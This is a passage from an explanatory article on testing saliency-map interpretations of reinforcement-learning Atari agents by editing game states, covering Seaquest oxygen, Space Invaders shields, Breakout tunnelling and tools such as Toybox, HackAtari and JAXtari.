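A suitable edit changes the ball's angle as it leaves the opponent's paddle, so that the ball arrives at an unusual height that the agent's paddle can still reach. If the agent is following a fixed routine, its paddle should go to the usual place and miss. If the agent moves its paddle to meet the ball and returns it about as often as in unedited games, the claim is false.

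The timing of the edit matters because this agent has a memory. If it works out the ball's path early in the flight, later maps may barely show the ball. A second edit that shifts the ball when it is halfway across can help detect this. If the agent responds to the early shift but not the late one, it has used the ball's position, so the fixed-routine explanation is wrong. The map would still have correctly shown that the ball mattered little at that later moment. The late shift has to leave the paddle enough time to reach the ball, or a miss would prove nothing. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions don't work well on agents with memory, so each rollout should contain only one edit.

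### The pellet, the inverted formation and the oxygen meter

Annasamy and Sycara built a variant of the DQN that is easier to inspect. For each action, the network stores 20 "keys", each tied to a fixed return between −25 and 25. It condenses the observation into 256 numbers, compares them with the keys, and computes the Q-value as a weighted average of the returns:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the return tied to key i, and the weight wᵢ increases with how well that key matches the observation. Another part of the network learns to rebuild the screen from the 256 numbers. Giving this part a key instead produces a picture of what the network associates with, for example, moving right and expecting a return of 25.

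In Ms. Pac-Man, these pictures contained yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the blobs were remembered positions of Pac-Man, and that the agent had memorised which way to go from each. They found only modest evidence for this. Matching the current screen to the pictures predicted the agent's move at best about 31% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. They write that 80–90% would have suggested memorisation.

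Annasamy and Sycara then tested whether the agent had memorised its moves by putting an extra pellet right next to a route it had followed in training. An agent that understands pellets should make the short detour to eat it, which would have been evidence against memorisation. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training. Annasamy and Sycara explain that their software gave no access to the game state, so a person had to play the game to set up the test. The pellet was therefore really in the game, and the agent could have eaten it, although Atrey and colleagues describe the test as a change to the pixels.

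In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, a strategy that succeeded against the roughly triangular formation of ships in training. When Annasamy and Sycara inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. This result is more informative because ignoring one pellet does little harm, while failing to clear the ships keeps the agent from reaching the next level.

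Both results fit the claim that the agent repeats what worked in training. They are weaker evidence about R. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the network probably did not register the pellet, because the agent was very confident in its moves. But an agent could register the pellet and still prefer its usual route. Comparing the 256 numbers with and without the pellet would have helped show which happened. Annasamy and Sycara also present the tests as individual examples, without saying how many they tried or how often the agent adapted.

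The test by Rupprecht and colleagues concerns the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Other researchers have interpreted saliency maps of this meter in conflicting ways. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) describes an agent that never learned to surface for oxygen. The meter was not salient, and the paper suggests that the agent may not have connected an empty meter with the end of the game. The agent in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) never learned to surface either, but its meter was somewhat salient, which the paper takes to mean that the agent knew the meter was important but not what to do about it. In *Action Q-Transformer* (2023), the meter was salient only when oxygen was running out, and the paper infers that the agent correctly recognised the need to refill. These were different agents, so all three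 explanations could be true, but a salient meter evidently doesn't show whether an agent will surface.

Rupprecht and colleagues trained a second network on 10,000 frames of play to generate realistic screens, then searched for screens on which the agent gave a high Q-value to a chosen action. Many of the screens for "up" showed low oxygen, as expected if the agent surfaces for air, but so did screens for every other action. They inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing when oxygen is low. In several rollouts, they then found that the agent died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions with enemies, though they give no counts.

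The claim could have failed this test, because most of the deaths could have been collisions. The result supports the claim about behaviour, but the suffocation has another explanation. Rupprecht and colleagues call "up" the only sensible action when oxygen is low, yet under the rules that Zahavy and colleagues describe, surfacing without a diver costs a life. An agent with no diver on board therefore has no safe way to refill, whatever it has learned about the meter. A state edit could separate the two explanations by starting the agent from the same position with high or low oxygen, and with or without a diver. If the agent hasn't connected low oxygen with surfacing, it should surface no more often when oxygen is low than when it is high, even with a diver on board. If it does surface more often at low oxygen with a diver on board, the claim is wrong, and a failure to collect divers becomes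 the more likely cause of the deaths.

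## Editing the game state instead of the picture

To start Seaquest with a full or empty oxygen tank, an experimenter has to change a number inside the running game. Painting a fuller meter on the screen would be easier, but the submarine would still run out of air at the same moment. If the agent then failed to surface in time, nobody could tell whether it had ignored the meter or responded to its false reading.

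### Where each edit enters

Atrey and colleagues draw the chain from the game state to the agent's actions as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For an agent that receives four frames at a time, the arrows amount to these equations:

xₜ = F(sₜ)

oₜ = (xₜ₋₃, xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

zₜ = f(oₜ)

aₜ ~ softmax(zₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

At decision t, the drawing function F turns the game state s into a screen x. The trained network f turns the observation o into the logits z, and the game rules T produce the next state from the current state and the action a.

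Editing the picture changes oₜ and can change the logits and the action, but T still applies to the unedited game state. Suppose an experimenter paints over one brick in a single frame of Breakout. The game draws the brick again on the next frame. Painting over it on every frame would keep it hidden from the agent, but the ball would still bounce off it.

A state edit replaces sₜ, and everything later in the chain follows from the new state. The game draws the gap, the ball flies through it, and the agent's later observations are consistent with both. Atrey and colleagues describe this using Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Editing the picture gives the pixels a second cause besides the game state, whereas editing the state leaves the drawing function intact.

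The blur in perturbation saliency shows why the second cause matters. Breakout draws its ball as a small solid block. Blurring the area turns the block into a pale smudge, which the game never draws, whatever the ball's coordinates. The network still produces logits for such a screen, but it was never trained on one. A change in the logits could therefore come from the loss of the ball or from the smudge.

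Some picture edits avoid this problem. Atrey and colleagues point out that their Breakout edits could also be made by manipulating pixels, for instance by copying the bricks to a new position. If the result matches what the game would have drawn, the network gives the same logits. The main benefit of a state edit for a single observation is therefore that the game draws the picture correctly. The experimenter needs the state edit for a rollout, because the rest of the game has to follow from the change.

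An edited screen is drawable if some setting of the game's variables would make the game draw it, and reachable if ordinary play can lead to that setting. State edits produce drawable screens, but an experimenter can easily set the variables to a combination that never occurs in play.

### Distortion, semantics-preserving and fat-hand edits

Atrey and colleagues classify edits by what they change.

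| Kind of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the brick wall in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed by accident | Moving the player to a new position |

They regard most changes saliency methods make as distortions, although painting over a whole object might fall into one of the other classes. The name "fat-hand" comes from the causal modelling literature, where it describes an experimenter who means to change one thing but also changes others.

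The same edit can belong to different classes depending on the concept. Mirroring the wall in Breakout preserves the tunnel but not its distance from the ball, so it is a fat-hand edit for a hypothesis about that distance. In Amidar, an experimenter might move the player towards one enemy to see how the agent reacts. This also changes the player's distance from the other four enemies and the passages it can enter next, and any of these changes could explain the reaction.

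The classification has no separate name for an edit that deliberately changes the concept and leaves everything else alone, such as emptying the oxygen tank in Seaquest or removing the shields in Space Invaders. These edits are needed to find out whether behaviour depends on a concept at all. Semantics-preserving edits instead test whether the agent's response carries over to a new instance of the same concept.

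### Tools for editing the game

Atrey and colleagues ran their experiments in Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten in the programming language Rust. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) introduced Toybox because the standard research software, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), runs the original game programs and gives no meaningful description of what is in their memory. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe a later version with three games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. An experimenter can pause a game at any point, export its state as readable text, change an entry and resume play. Each experiment in the 2019 paper took fewer than 200 lines of code, not counting the code needed to load the agents.

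Toybox is also faster than ALE. On a laptop, it ran Breakout at about 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 for ALE. Through the Python interface that most researchers use, both slowed down by roughly 95%, Toybox to 7,200 and ALE to 3,400. The advantage was smallest in Space Invaders, where Toybox ran at 5,200 through that interface and ALE at 3,900.

It is harder to establish how closely the rewritten games match the originals. Atari never published the source code, and even the manuals contain mistakes, such as a row of bricks in the Breakout manual that doesn't exist in the game. The hardware also causes quirks in the originals. In Amidar, for example, the console draws only some of the moving figures on each frame, so an enemy can be missing from a screenshot. Foley and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reproduce the games bug for bug.

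Tosch and colleagues therefore compared how well agents learned in Toybox and ALE. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms and had every agent play 30 games. Scores and rankings were similar in both versions of Breakout and Amidar. They could not compare scores in Space Invaders because Toybox has only the game's first level. Similar scores suggest that the two versions are about equally difficult, but they don't show that agents rely on the same objects in both.

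Experimenters can instead keep the original game and edit its memory. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates 50 variations of 16 games this way. Earlier researchers had worked out what many of the 128 bytes in the console's memory mean. In the road-crossing game Freeway, bytes 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, so setting them to zero turns every car black. An experimenter can also apply a rule at each step. To make the opponent in Pong stand still after returning the ball, the software compares the ball's last two positions and, while the ball is heading towards the agent, keeps putting the opponent's paddle back where it was.

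Memory edits work on agents trained on the original games, which is useful for checking claims in published papers. But they can only change what the game keeps in memory. In the platform game Kangaroo, the program itself fixes where the ladders are, so HackAtari can't move them.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), also called JAXAtari, rewrites more than 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. Each game is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so an experimenter can change the state between any two steps. The software also supports "internal" modifications, which alter the rules or artwork before the game starts, and "post-step" modifications, which adjust the state after every step.

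The games run at a million steps per second or more, and training an agent from pixels for 100 million steps takes under an hour on one graphics processor. This makes it practical to repeat a test on many separately trained agents.

JAXtari also differs from the original games. Its developers aimed to make its games as hard to learn as the originals, and checked this by comparing learning curves in 15 games, with three training runs each. They also had language models compare the code with the manuals and had people play the two versions side by side. They warn that small differences in timing and collisions may remain, and that such differences prevent agents trained in one simulator from being transferred directly to another. An experimenter who uses a rewritten game therefore normally has to train a new agent on it, and that agent's behavior is only indirect evidence about an agent in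 an older paper.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, took a different approach and rebuilt the console. Their software runs the original game programs, and on all 64 games they tested, every byte of memory and every pixel matched the reference emulator. It can also calculate derivatives through the console, such as how the screen would change if the player pushed the joystick slightly further to the right. (The version written in JAX is called JAXTARI, but it is a separate project from the rewritten games.)

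This gives researchers a complicated system in which they already know the right answer. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon. Yet the ordinary derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny push doesn't change it. Someone who relied on that derivative would wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the whole-number position with a smooth approximation, all of the effect of pushing right was on the cannon, as it should be.

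The ground truth here covers the console (F and T in the equations above), while the network f remains opaque. Maier and colleagues state that they did not study a trained agent and that their derivatives explain the console, whose workings are known. A method that fails on the console is suspect, but one that succeeds there could still explain a network incorrectly.

| Tool | What it gives access to | Runs the original program | Games |
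|---|---|---|---|
| Toybox | A readable record of the game state | No | 3 |
| HackAtari | Bytes in the console's memory | Yes | 16 |
| JAXtari | The game state and the game's source code | No | More than 45 |
| Differentiable console | The console's full memory, with derivatives | Yes | 64 |

### Carrying out one edit

Suppose an experimenter tests the fixed-routine hypothesis about Pong from the previous section by moving the ball to an unusual height. For simplicity, assume the agent receives four stacked frames and has no other memory.

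The experimenter should decide in advance which moments to edit, such as every time the ball crosses the middle of the screen on its way to the agent. Choosing frames because their saliency maps look striking would bring back the bias the test is supposed to remove. At each moment, the experimenter saves the game state and the few states before it.

The next step is to edit the variable, along with anything that has to agree with it. The ball has to end up somewhere the paddle can reach. It also helps to run the game for a few steps and export the state again to check that the change has lasted.

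Experimenters can easily get the stacked frames wrong. Suppose the ball's height in the last four frames was 30, 32, 34 and 36 pixels, and the edit adds 20. If the experimenter changes only the current state, the agent receives heights of 30, 32, 34 and 56. The ball seems to have jumped 22 pixels in one step instead of 2, so the agent may react to an impossible speed. The correct stack is 50, 52, 54 and 56. The experimenter can produce it by returning to the state three decisions earlier, moving the ball there, and replaying the agent's original actions so that the game draws all four frames.

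The experimenter can now run the network on the original and edited stacks and compare the preferred action and the logits, ignoring any shift that all the logits share. To help interpret the size of the effect, the experimenter can also change the digits of the score as a control. This alters a patch of pixels without affecting where the ball will go, so the network's outputs should change clearly more when the ball is edited than when the digits are.

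The last step is to let the agent play on from both the edited and unedited states. Because many agents choose their actions partly at random, Foley and colleagues ran 30 trials for each condition in their Breakout tests. They gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play in each trial. Using the same random seeds for both rollouts reduces noise in the comparison, at least until the two games diverge.

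Two further controls can catch faults in the test itself. The first is to export a state and reload it unchanged, which should reproduce the original rollout exactly if the seeds are the same. The second is to make an edit that is bound to change the agent's behaviour, such as moving the ball to the opposite end of the paddle's range, and check whether the chosen measurement detects the change.

Thirty trials per condition can detect only large effects. If the agent returns the ball half the time in both conditions, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so chance will often produce a gap of 10 points. Adding trials reduces this error, but the experimenter has to test several agents, each trained the same way from a different random start, to learn whether the result holds for more than one agent.

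### Edits that do not do what they seem to do

A game can undo an edit to its state. Tosch and colleagues studied the original Amidar and concluded that its enemies move in fixed loops, probably because the program reads their positions from a lookup table. If an experimenter moves such an enemy next to the player, it appears there for one frame and then "teleports" to the next position in the table. If the agent carries on as before in a rollout, the experimenter learns little about whether it avoids enemies, because the enemy was gone before the agent could react.

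Toybox avoids this problem by offering other movement rules, under which an enemy's next position depends on its current one. For example, enemies can turn at random at each junction, or chase the player when it comes into view. But these rules also make the enemies move in ways the agent never saw in training. To measure the effect of an enemy's position, an experimenter should therefore first change the rule without moving any enemies, and use those games as the baseline.

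Games can also store the same information in more than one place. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in bytes 21 and 50 of the console's memory. Delfosse and colleagues found that changing byte 21 moves the paddle, but a change to byte 50 has no effect and the game overwrites it at the next step. Someone who had changed only byte 50 might have reported that the agent doesn't respond to the opponent.

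In other cases the edit lasts but makes the task impossible. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart. The agent never scored at the horizontal angles, but no player could have, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever without touching a brick or reaching the paddle. The JAXtari developers warn more generally that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. One remedy is to train a fresh agent on the edited game to see what score is possible.

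### Removing the shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, which shoot back. Three shields stand between them and stop shots from both sides. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the area above the player's ship was often salient for both the actor and the critic. They suggested that this may help the agent determine whether it is protected from enemy fire or has a clear shot. In the template, the suggestion becomes:

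{area above the ship} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {whether a shield is overhead}, resulting in {sheltering under shields and firing when the way is clear}

Tosch and colleagues ran a test in Toybox that is relevant to the sheltering part. They removed all but one of the three shields to see whether the agent would use the remaining one more often, and repeated this for each shield. For comparison, they ran games with all the shields and with none. They recorded the agent's horizontal position at every step as well as the score, because the score alone doesn't fully describe the agent's behaviour.

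An agent that looks for shelter should spend more time under a shield when it is the only one left, and should have no reason to prefer that position when there are no shields. But the agent's favourite positions did not appear to change in any of the tests.

This is fairly good evidence that the shields did not determine where this agent positioned its ship. Two effects may have cancelled out, because removing a shield exposes the ship but also opens a line of fire. But they would have had to cancel in every condition, which seems unlikely.

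The test is weaker evidence about the original claim, because Greydanus and colleagues studied a different agent, with a memory, that played the original game. Tosch and colleagues call their version of Space Invaders "fairly uninteresting" because even random moves score fairly well in it, so an agent trained there may never have needed shelter. The original game may be different. When Delfosse and colleagues removed its shields, the average score of agents trained with shields fell from 724 to 496, while agents trained without shields averaged 1,181. The first group seems to have adapted poorly to a game that was still playable, but we can't tell from the scores whether those agents had been sheltering.

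The position histograms also leave out firing. To test the other half of the claim, an experimenter could save states in which the ship is under a shield, remove only that shield, and count the shots over the next second or two. An agent that waits for a clear shot should fire more often once the shield is gone. If new saliency maps of these states show the area above the ship just as bright without the shield, the brightness probably comes from something else, such as falling shots or the aliens.

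### Generated frames that change the action

With a state edit, a person decides what to change and then observes how the agent responds. Olson, Neal and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019). They chose an action the agent had not taken and had a neural network generate a similar screen on which the agent would supposedly take it. They call the result a counterfactual state, although it is a picture with no game state behind it.

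The method uses the agent's last hidden layer, which represents an observation as 256 numbers. One network learns to compress these into a point w with 128 coordinates and to expand it again. A second learns to compress the screen into 16 numbers, and a third learns to redraw the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. During training, the second network is penalized if its 16 numbers carry information about the agent's action, so that the third has to get that information from the probabilities.

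To find a picture for a new action a′, the method starts at the point w₀ that belongs to the original screen and searches for a point w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | w))

where π(a′ | w) is the probability that the agent would choose a′ if its hidden layer were in the state that w describes. The first term keeps w close to w₀, and the second falls as the new action becomes more probable. The drawing network then combines the original 16 numbers with the action probabilities at w to produce the new frame.

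Olson and colleagues applied this to agents in four games. In one Seaquest example, the generated frame has an extra enemy on the left, and the new action is to turn the submarine around and fire. They conclude that the agent understands where enemies appear and which way the submarine faces. Like people who interpret saliency maps, they are inferring from a picture what the agent represents, and that inference needs the same kind of test.

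Olson and colleagues evaluated their generated frames by asking people how realistic they looked. Thirty participants without expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 images on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, the generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between the real and generated frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.458). This is weak evidence that the generated frames are realistic, since a test can easily miss a difference that exists, and the averages were almost a full point apart.

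The participants also watched the agent play and rated how well they understood it before and after seeing ten generated frames next to the originals. Ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Even a clear improvement would have shown only that people felt they understood the agent better. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that an objective measure would be better.

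A follow-up, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), describes such a measure. Participants had to work out which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed, with and without explanations. One group received generated frames, and another received explanations from a simpler nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar stored examples.

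*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compares a newer method of generating frames with Olson and colleagues' method, and includes an agent that can't see its own laser cannon. Neither method moved the cannon in the example frames for this agent, even when the new action was the opposite of the original. For a normal agent, both methods sometimes changed the cannon. Generated frames can therefore suggest what an agent ignores, but these are only a few examples, and the cannon might have moved in others.

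None of this guarantees that the game could draw a generated frame, let alone reach it through play. The drawing network imitates the game's pictures without following its rules. One of the Seaquest frames contains two submarines, which no state of the game would produce. In Space Invaders, small objects such as shots tend to disappear. A missing shot could be the change that would make the agent stop dodging, or a drawing error, and the picture looks the same in both cases. The search also checks only that the point w leads to the new action. It never gives the finished frame to the agent, which might respond to it with a different action.

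Editing the state can settle such cases. For the Seaquest example, an experimenter could load a similar state in JAXtari, which includes the game, and add an enemy on the left at the position shown in the generated frame. If the agent turns and fires much more often than without the enemy, then an enemy there does influence its behaviour, as the generated frame suggested. Adding the enemy on the right instead would show whether its position matters or only its presence.

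## Breakout: does the agent aim at the tunnel?

The tunnelling claim goes back to February 2015, when the DQN team published its results in *Nature*. In a blog post that month, Kumaran and Hassabis, who both worked on the project, listed tunnelling among the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". They also attributed a purpose to the agent, writing that it dug the tunnel "so the ball could bounce around the back". The agent's play did have that effect, but we can't tell from a high score whether the agent hit one end of the wall because an opening there would earn more points later.

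In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues described another DQN agent, which dug its tunnel on the left side of the wall. If an agent nearly always tunnels in the same place, its ordinary games show little about what it would do with a tunnel elsewhere.

Greydanus and colleagues then used saliency maps to study tunnelling in a 2017 workshop paper. They had expected possible tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and stay that way. Instead, the agent seemed to enter and leave a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and the site then stayed salient until the tunnel was finished. They kept this claim in the 2018 version, but added that it was unclear how such agents learn and represent tunnelling.

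Greydanus and colleagues saw a change in the critic's map, although the word "mode" suggests a change in how the agent plays. They also made maps of copies of the agent saved during training. As training went on, the critic's saliency gathered in the upper left corner of the wall, while the actor's settled on the ball and the paddle. Recorded games would have been enough for a first check of whether the agent's play changes too. If it does, more of its shots should go to the far left after the tunnel site lights up than before. In their survey of the field, Atrey and colleagues listed the claim as one not tested by experiment.

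*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) gives different interpretations of tunnelling for two versions of its agent, both based on attention saliency maps. The version with sharp maps attended to the end of the tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete. Nikulin and colleagues took this as a sign that it treats shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. The other version plays better but has coarse maps, and its attention stayed on the upper part of the screen even after the ball had moved elsewhere. They speculated that this version has no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

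### Moving the bricks

Atrey and colleagues put the tunnelling claim into their template:

{bricks} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to identify a partially complete tunnel}, resulting in {moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it}

They tested it on one A2C agent, which they had trained for 40 million steps with the default settings of a standard software package. They call the choice of agent arbitrary because they were interested in the method. In the unedited frame, the tunnel through the bricks was highly salient. They then edited the game state and made new maps, expecting the tunnel to stay almost equally salient wherever it was.

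| Edit | Expected saliency on the tunnel | What Atrey and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the bricks | Similar, at the tunnel's new position | Different in pattern and intensity |
| Mirror the bricks, ball and paddle | A mirror image of the original | Different in pattern and intensity |
| Shift the bricks left | About the same | Weaker |
| Shift the bricks right | About the same | Stronger |
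| Move the bricks, ball and paddle left | About the same | Still dependent on location |

The tunnel's distance from the paddle could explain why the saliency changed when the bricks moved. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so shifting the bricks right may have brought the tunnel closer to it, and shifting them left may have moved the tunnel further away. Atrey and colleagues therefore moved the ball and the paddle as well.

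The full reflection is the most informative of these edits because it preserves every distance. Any good plan for the original position is also good for the mirrored one with left and right swapped, as long as the edit also mirrors the ball's direction and all four stacked frames.

A reflection also avoids a problem with sideways shifts. The wall in Breakout spans the playing area, so shifting it sideways leaves a gap at one edge unless the experimenter moves the displaced bricks to the other side. That gap is a kind of tunnel and could draw some of the saliency.

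Atrey and colleagues conclude that location may explain why tunnels and saliency appear together, or at least that the link depends heavily on location. They also write that the aiming hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

The evidence consists of saliency maps and plots for edited frames of one agent's play, without a statistical test. The paper's two Amidar studies do include correlations and p-values. A test matters here because saliency can change quickly in ordinary play. In Greydanus and colleagues' example, the far left of the wall went from dim to bright within 20 frames, so two unedited frames with the same tunnel could also have different maps. Repeating the reflection on a few hundred frames, and comparing the differences with those between neighbouring unedited frames, would show how much of the change comes from the edit.

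The maps also leave the last part of the hypothesis untested, which is about where the agent sends the ball.

### One brick left in the column

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had tested the agent's behaviour. Tosch and colleagues started a PPO agent in games where a single brick blocked an otherwise finished tunnel. To set up each game, they removed every other brick in that column and left the other columns intact. Breakout's wall has 18 columns of six bricks, so doing this for every brick gave 108 starting positions. They scored each brick by the median number of steps the agent took to knock it out.

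An agent that aims at tunnels should do well here, since one accurate shot completes the tunnel. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. If each step covers four frames, as is usual, that is about 1 to 27 seconds.

The agent cleared one column in the centre very quickly. It took somewhat longer to clear the column immediately to the left and some bricks in the upper left, and all the other bricks took about equally long. Tosch and colleagues write that an agent able to build tunnels should have produced a symmetrical pattern. When they watched the agent play, they saw it hit the ball to predictable places regardless of which bricks were there.

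An earlier paper by Foley, Tosch and colleagues includes the same test on two PPO agents, one trained for five times as long as the other.

| | 10 million training steps | 50 million training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in normal play | 407 | 777 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 86 | 154 |
| Where the agent preferred to send the ball | Right side | Centre column |

In Toybox, each of the game's two walls is worth 432 points, so the maximum score is 864. The longer-trained agent therefore averaged about 90% of the maximum, apparently without being able to finish a tunnel quickly wherever one was available. Foley and colleagues conclude that their agents "are only good at making one specific tunnel" and are comfortable rejecting the hypothesis that the agents would exploit a tunnel anywhere on the board.

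That conclusion seems right for these two agents, but uneven times alone wouldn't establish it. Some columns may be harder to hit even for a perfect player, and a brick at the bottom of the wall is easier to reach than one at the top. The difference between left and right is stronger evidence, since a column on the left should be about as easy to hit as its mirror image on the right, unless the ball tends to start off in one direction.

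It would also help to know how quickly a good player could hit these bricks. If even an excellent player needed 300 steps to hit most of them, we could learn little from a time of 400 steps about whether the agent was trying. A program that searches ahead for the best shot would provide a lower limit, and a player that returns every ball without aiming would show how long a brick takes to hit by chance.

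Foley and colleagues also left a single brick on the board and timed how long each agent took to hit it. The longer-trained agent cleared many more of these bricks quickly than the other, but the results again showed no symmetry or obvious pattern. They suspected that the agents' aim had improved more in some parts of the screen than in others. They also suggested that the agent might have memorised a sequence of moves, or that it might have only learned to survive and not been aiming the ball at all.

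### Launching the ball at unfamiliar angles

Another test by Foley and colleagues helps to rule out memorised moves. They launched the ball at a range of angles, only a few of which had appeared in training, and let each agent play 30 one-life games from each angle. An agent that repeats a fixed sequence of paddle movements should miss the ball almost immediately when it comes from a new direction. Tosch and colleagues report the same kind of test for one agent, using 72 angles.

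The agents coped better than Foley and colleagues had expected. The longer-trained agent cleared the whole wall in at least one of its 30 games from every launch angle except the horizontal ones, from which nobody can score. Its results varied a lot from game to game, but an agent that had memorised its moves would hardly ever do this, so it must be using the ball's position or direction to decide where to move the paddle.

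The agent had more trouble with vertical launches. Sometimes it kept the ball in the middle of the screen, repeatedly hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle and making no progress. A person would soon hit the ball off-centre to send it somewhere else. The agent could evidently return the ball without aiming it at the remaining bricks.

This may also explain the fast column in the tunnel test. Foley and colleagues report that the agent typically positioned its paddle so that the ball went straight up after the launch. If so, its first shots would tend to hit the centre whether or not a nearly finished tunnel was there.

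The launch test also makes it less likely that the agent did badly in the tunnel test simply because the games were unfamiliar, since the agent could keep playing after a large change to the ball's path. But it might be more sensitive to changes in the bricks, which the launch test can't rule out.

### What the agent might be doing instead

Atrey and colleagues measured whether the highlight follows the tunnel, and Tosch and colleagues measured whether the ball does. One can happen without the other. If the network represents tunnels equally well everywhere but the agent is only skilled at sending the ball to one place, the highlight could follow the tunnel when the ball doesn't. If the agent aims well at every tunnel but the saliency method registers some of them only weakly, the ball would follow the tunnel and the highlight wouldn't.

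The tunnel test counts strongly against the PPO agents having a general ability to aim at tunnels. It also counts against Nikulin and colleagues' suggestion, at least for these agents. An agent that sees only the last four frames can't remember where it has struck before, so it would have to work this out from the missing bricks. It should then send the ball toward any column with five of its six bricks gone, but for most columns it didn't.

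The agent may still aim at tunnels, but only where it usually makes them. The table compares this weaker claim with other possible rules.

| Possible rule | Nearly finished tunnel in an unusual column | Usual column filled in again | Unfamiliar launch angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at any tunnel | Last brick falls quickly | Fewer shots go there | Agent returns the ball |
| Aim at tunnels in the usual column only | Last brick falls slowly | Fewer shots go there | Agent returns the ball |
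| Send the ball to the usual column, whatever the bricks | Last brick falls slowly | Just as many shots go there | Agent returns the ball |
| Repeat a fixed sequence of moves | Last brick falls slowly | Just as many shots go there | Agent misses the ball |
| Result for the PPO agents | Slow in most columns | No published count | Often returns the ball |

The tunnel test makes the first rule unlikely, and the launch test makes the last one unlikely. To choose between the middle two, we need to know whether the agent sends the ball to its favourite column because of the opening. Tosch and colleagues remarked that the ball went to predictable places regardless of the bricks, which favours the rule that ignores the bricks. But they based this on watching games, and a moderate change in the proportion of shots is easy to miss that way.

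An experimenter could settle this by starting the same agent many times with a complete wall and many times with a nearly finished tunnel in the centre, then recording the column where each shot first reaches the wall. Suppose 30% of shots go to the centre when the wall is complete. If that rises to 50% with the tunnel, the tunnel affects where the agent sends the ball, which supports the weaker claim. If it stays at 30%, the agent sends the ball there anyway, and the tunnel is a by-product of hitting the same place repeatedly.

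Atrey and colleagues' maps are compatible with both rules. If an agent aims only at tunnels in its usual column, a tunnel there could well be more salient than one elsewhere. But an agent that ignores the bricks when choosing its moves could produce a similar map, because the critic's forecast should be higher when the agent's usual shots are about to go through a gap. That rise in the forecast could also produce the bright patch that Greydanus and colleagues saw on the left of the wall, even if their agent had not changed how it played.

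Tosch and colleagues say they showed saliency maps to be misleading "in at least one case". Their tunnel result makes the popular interpretation less plausible, but it comes from a PPO agent, whereas Greydanus and colleagues' maps came from an A3C agent with a memory. Atrey and colleagues used a third kind of agent. To show that a particular map was misleading about tunnels, a researcher would need to make the map and run the tunnel test on the same agent.

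### Later tests

The two Toybox papers are not a full replication, because the longer-trained agent in the first is probably the same agent as in the second. Both have the same training method, number of training steps and favourite column. The shorter-trained agent in the first paper prefers the right side, which suggests that the favourite place can vary between agents. Tosch and colleagues trained ten PPO agents in Breakout to compare Toybox with the original game, but they report the tunnel test for only one.

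A limited search found no later test of tunnelling on newer agents, so it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the result.

The original claim was about a DQN agent, and neither Toybox paper applied the tunnel test to one. The result could be different for a DQN agent, because in Beylier and colleagues' recolouring test the DQN agents' play collapsed but the PPO agents' play did not. A DQN agent may therefore rely on the bricks in a way that the PPO agents in the tunnel test did not. It might aim at gaps, or unfamiliar brick colours might just disrupt its network. Running the one-brick test on several separately trained DQN agents would help show which.

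## Amidar: does the agent use the score display and watch nearby enemies?

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues edited the wall and measured saliency, but not where the agent sent the ball. Their other two case studies use Amidar, a maze game with five patrolling enemies. As in Breakout, they used an A2C agent trained for 40 million steps. When they edited the displayed score, they measured both saliency and the agent's play, so we can compare the two. When they moved the enemies, they again measured only saliency, but researchers at the same laboratory had already tested how Amidar agents behave around enemies.

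### A score display as salient as the player

The player's yellow figure was almost always salient, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the score display was often just as salient, and stayed so throughout the game. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with more reward. Or it might have memorised a table that links each score to an action, which could work because the game is deterministic. In their template, the hypothesis becomes:

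{score} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to find its way around the board by the score}, resulting in {taking much the same route in every game}

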